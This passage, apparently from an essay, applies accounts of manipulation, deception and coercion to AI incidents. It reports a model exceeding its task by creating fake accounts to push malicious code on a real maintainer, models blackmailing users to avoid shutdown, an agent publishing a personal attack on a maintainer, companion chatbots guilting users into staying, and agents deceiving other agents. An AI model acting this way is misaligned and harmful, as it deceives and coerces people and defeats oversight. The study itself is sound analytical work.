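Most of the five questions are easy to answer here. The fake accounts didn't threaten the maintainer or prevent a refusal. They were meant to make the maintainer believe, falsely, that several independent people supported the change, which could work only if the maintainer didn't know where the accounts came from. They also exploited people's tendency to follow others' choices. No maintainer who knew the facts would have approved the code. Since the attempt failed, Susser and colleagues would call it at most attempted manipulation, and Jones and Bergen would need evidence that the maintainer believed the supporters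 were real before calling it deception. El-Sayed and colleagues could still call the messages manipulative, because their definition depends on what the messages were likely to do.

It is hard to say who, if anyone, intended the deception in the Mythos 5 case. The Zurich researchers meant to hide their accounts, but AISI says that nobody instructed Mythos 5 to deceive. AISI had given the model internet access and switched off some of its safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, adds that a mistake in the instructions had ruled out the intended solution, which made the task very hard or impossible to solve within the rules. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because the model also went beyond its task in some runs with the right instructions. If manipulation requires intention, either the model intended to mislead the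 maintainer or nobody manipulated the maintainer.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of AISI's 43 runs with the model. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). But the model had referred to its targets as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. If it believed they were, it is less clear that it meant to deceive anyone.

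Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this for AISI by replaying the episode in a simulation. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked directly after about four such edits, the model usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the limits of its task. But when it continued the task, it still attacked in every sample they observed, even after 16 edits. Adding a section with an instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

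The model also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues found clearly invalid reasons only for the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and think the most likely motive was finishing the task.

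In their war game, Sahbane and colleagues defined belief only by how an agent acts. By that definition, Mythos 5 didn't believe that the maintainer was simulated, whatever it wrote, because evidence that the maintainer was real made no difference to whether the model attacked. It didn't believe that the maintainer was real either. It was indifferent to the question, which is close to the attitude that Klenk thinks is typical of manipulators.

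In judging deception, though, Mythos 5's belief about the supporters matters more than its belief about the maintainer. It had created the supporters' accounts itself and timed their messages for the impression they would give, which is good evidence of strategic deception even if it never decided whether the maintainer was a real person. That question matters more for judging how much harm the model was prepared to do.

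Other models behaved similarly in 100 simulated scenarios based on the incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while two of the eight models never did. Later Anthropic models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing them, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

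### Companions that won't say goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants, and some users say goodbye to them before closing the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps responded to these goodbyes. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye, 200 times for each app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used at least one tactic that the researchers classed as emotional manipulation. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for mental well-being, used none of these tactics.

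De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 people, who each chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. The researchers told them to say goodbye and randomly assigned Jessie's reply. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average time before leaving | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the person a calm and peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
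| "I exist solely for you, remember?", with a plea to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Complains that the person is leaving without answering | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabs the person's arm, in words, and forbids them to go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

The imaginary grab only sounds like coercion, since the button for ending the conversation still worked and nothing bad would happen to anyone who used it. The plea to stay is an open appeal to guilt, so the accounts disagree about it just as they do about the shopping assistant's. It may also be deceptive, because it includes the claim that Jessie needs the user, which some people might believe.

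The results complicate the question about weaknesses, because guilt didn't explain why anyone stayed. Curiosity explained the effect of the promise to say one more thing, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after every tactic. Enjoyment explained none of these effects. Many people were also being polite. One participant who was forbidden to leave offered to come back after eight that evening. A tester who correctly recorded the companion's appeal to guilt, but nothing else, would have been wrong about how the message affected people.

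Guilt might matter more outside the laboratory. The participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes and said goodbye because the researchers had told them to. De Freitas and colleagues note that guilt usually requires an established relationship, so someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year could react very differently.

The promise to say one more thing kept people longest, though it looks the most harmless. It hides nothing if the companion, Jessie, really has something to add. But the researchers had written the promise in advance, so Jessie presumably had nothing particular in mind and had to think of something when the person asked. If so, the promise led people to believe, falsely, that Jessie already had something to say, which made it more deceptive than the open plea.

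The evidence on endorsement is unusually direct, because the users of real apps have just said that they are leaving. In a sample of participants who replied to one of the manipulative messages, 75.4% repeated that they were leaving. A minute's delay is a trivial loss, but few of these people seem to have decided that they wanted to stay. People in a further experiment evidently didn't think that manipulation has to be hidden. They found such farewells manipulative and were more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the companion was needy or coercive.

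It is less certain that anyone planned these farewells. The companies behind the five apps make money from advertising, subscriptions or other purchases, so they have a reason to keep people talking. De Freitas and colleagues take the contrast with Flourish as a sign that a company's aims affect how its app behaves. That is plausible, but the audit recorded only what the chatbots wrote. Character.ai lets users create their own characters, and a clingy character may just say what clingy characters say in stories. Under the explanatory test from Cardiff University, the farewells would be manipulative even if nobody planned them, as long as the apps kept producing them partly because these messages delayed people's departure. Outsiders would need the companies' training and design records to find out whether that happened.

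### Blackmail and a public attack

El-Sayed and colleagues left physical coercion out of their 2024 taxonomy for lack of evidence. But threats don't require physical force, and in simulated scenarios tested in 2025, models from several companies blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026).

Blackmail is easy to sort by the first question because it threatens the target with something bad unless they comply. Like any threat, it has to be open, and it needn't involve false statements. Whether it is coercion depends on whether the target could reasonably refuse. Someone might ignore a threat to expose an embarrassing hobby, but might not be able to if they would lose a job or a marriage.

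Tarsney's test doesn't help much with blackmail, because the relevant information includes the threat. A well-informed person might calmly conclude that giving in is the best course, and then the blackmail hasn't moved them away from the choice they endorse. A tester could compare their choice with the one they would have made without the threat, but only after recognizing the threat as the problem. This is a good reason to ask about threats separately and first.

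The 2025 threats came from experiments, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in preventing them in the original tests. Lynch and colleagues also mention a real incident, in which an AI agent offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and a human maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to try to force a change of mind.

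The attack differs from ordinary blackmail because the agent did the damage before the maintainer had any chance to prevent it. The attack could put pressure on the maintainer only if more attacks might follow or if the agent might withdraw the article. Otherwise it was retaliation, which can frighten other people into compliance but gives its victim no reason to comply. The article also targeted its readers, whom it would persuade if it was accurate and deceive if it was false. The same text could therefore coerce the maintainer while deceiving its readers.

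### When the target is an AI agent too

All of these accounts are mainly about influence on humans, but AI agents increasingly deal with one another. Suppose a customer sends her AI agent to discuss phone plans with the shopping assistant. The assistant tells the agent that the old plan is about to end, and the agent switches her to the new one without her ever seeing the message.

*Inter-Agent Influence* defines three parallel categories for such cases, based on whether the target comes to prefer the requested action (persuasion), acts on false information (deception) or acts to avoid a bad consequence (coercion).

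These definitions don't require the target to feel or be aware of anything. An agent may be unable to suffer, but it can still depend on a tool, a completed task or a good score, and another agent can threaten to take these away. The false deadline counts as deception because the customer's agent used it as a fact in its decision. The study found that AI agents can already influence one another's decisions in all three ways.

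The definitions require the influencer to act strategically and deliberately, so the problem of intention remains. The study has no category for manipulation, so it counts social pressure as persuasion, and presumably appeals to guilt as well. That seems too lenient when the target is a person, since guilt can make people act against their own judgement. It is more defensible when the target is software, unless the software has an autonomy of its own that someone could damage.

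The usual worries about hidden influence apply better to the customer than to her agent, because she pays for the new plan and had no chance to question the deadline. It therefore makes sense to divide the five questions between them. The questions about threats, false information and exploited weaknesses concern how the agent reached its decision. For the other two, a tester should ask whether the influence was hidden from the customer and whether she would endorse the result if she knew its history. She could at least find out how the result came about if the agent kept a readable record of its conversations.

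The table compares the accounts on one example from each case. It also applies the definitions from *Inter-Agent Influence* to human targets, for whom they were not designed.

| Case | Susser and colleagues | Jones and Bergen | El-Sayed and colleagues | Tarsney | *Inter-Agent Influence* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comment based on invented experience | Manipulation by the researchers | Deception, if readers believed it | Manipulation, if it was likely to damage readers' judgement | Misleading about the writer, and perhaps about the topic | Deception |
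| Fake supporters of malicious code | Attempted manipulation, if the model can intend it | Attempted deception | Manipulation, because it was likely to mislead | Misleading | Attempted deception |
| Companion's plea to stay | A bad reason, openly given | Persuasion, and deception if users believe it needs them | Manipulation through guilt | Manipulative, if informed users would rather have left | Persuasion by social pressure |
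| Blackmail that leaves no reasonable choice | Coercion | Coercion | Coercion | No objection, if an informed target would give in | Coercion |
| False deadline given to a customer's AI agent | No clear verdict, because the account concerns people's decisions | Deception, if an agent can hold false beliefs | No clear verdict, because the definitions concern human users | Depends on what the customer would endorse | Deception |
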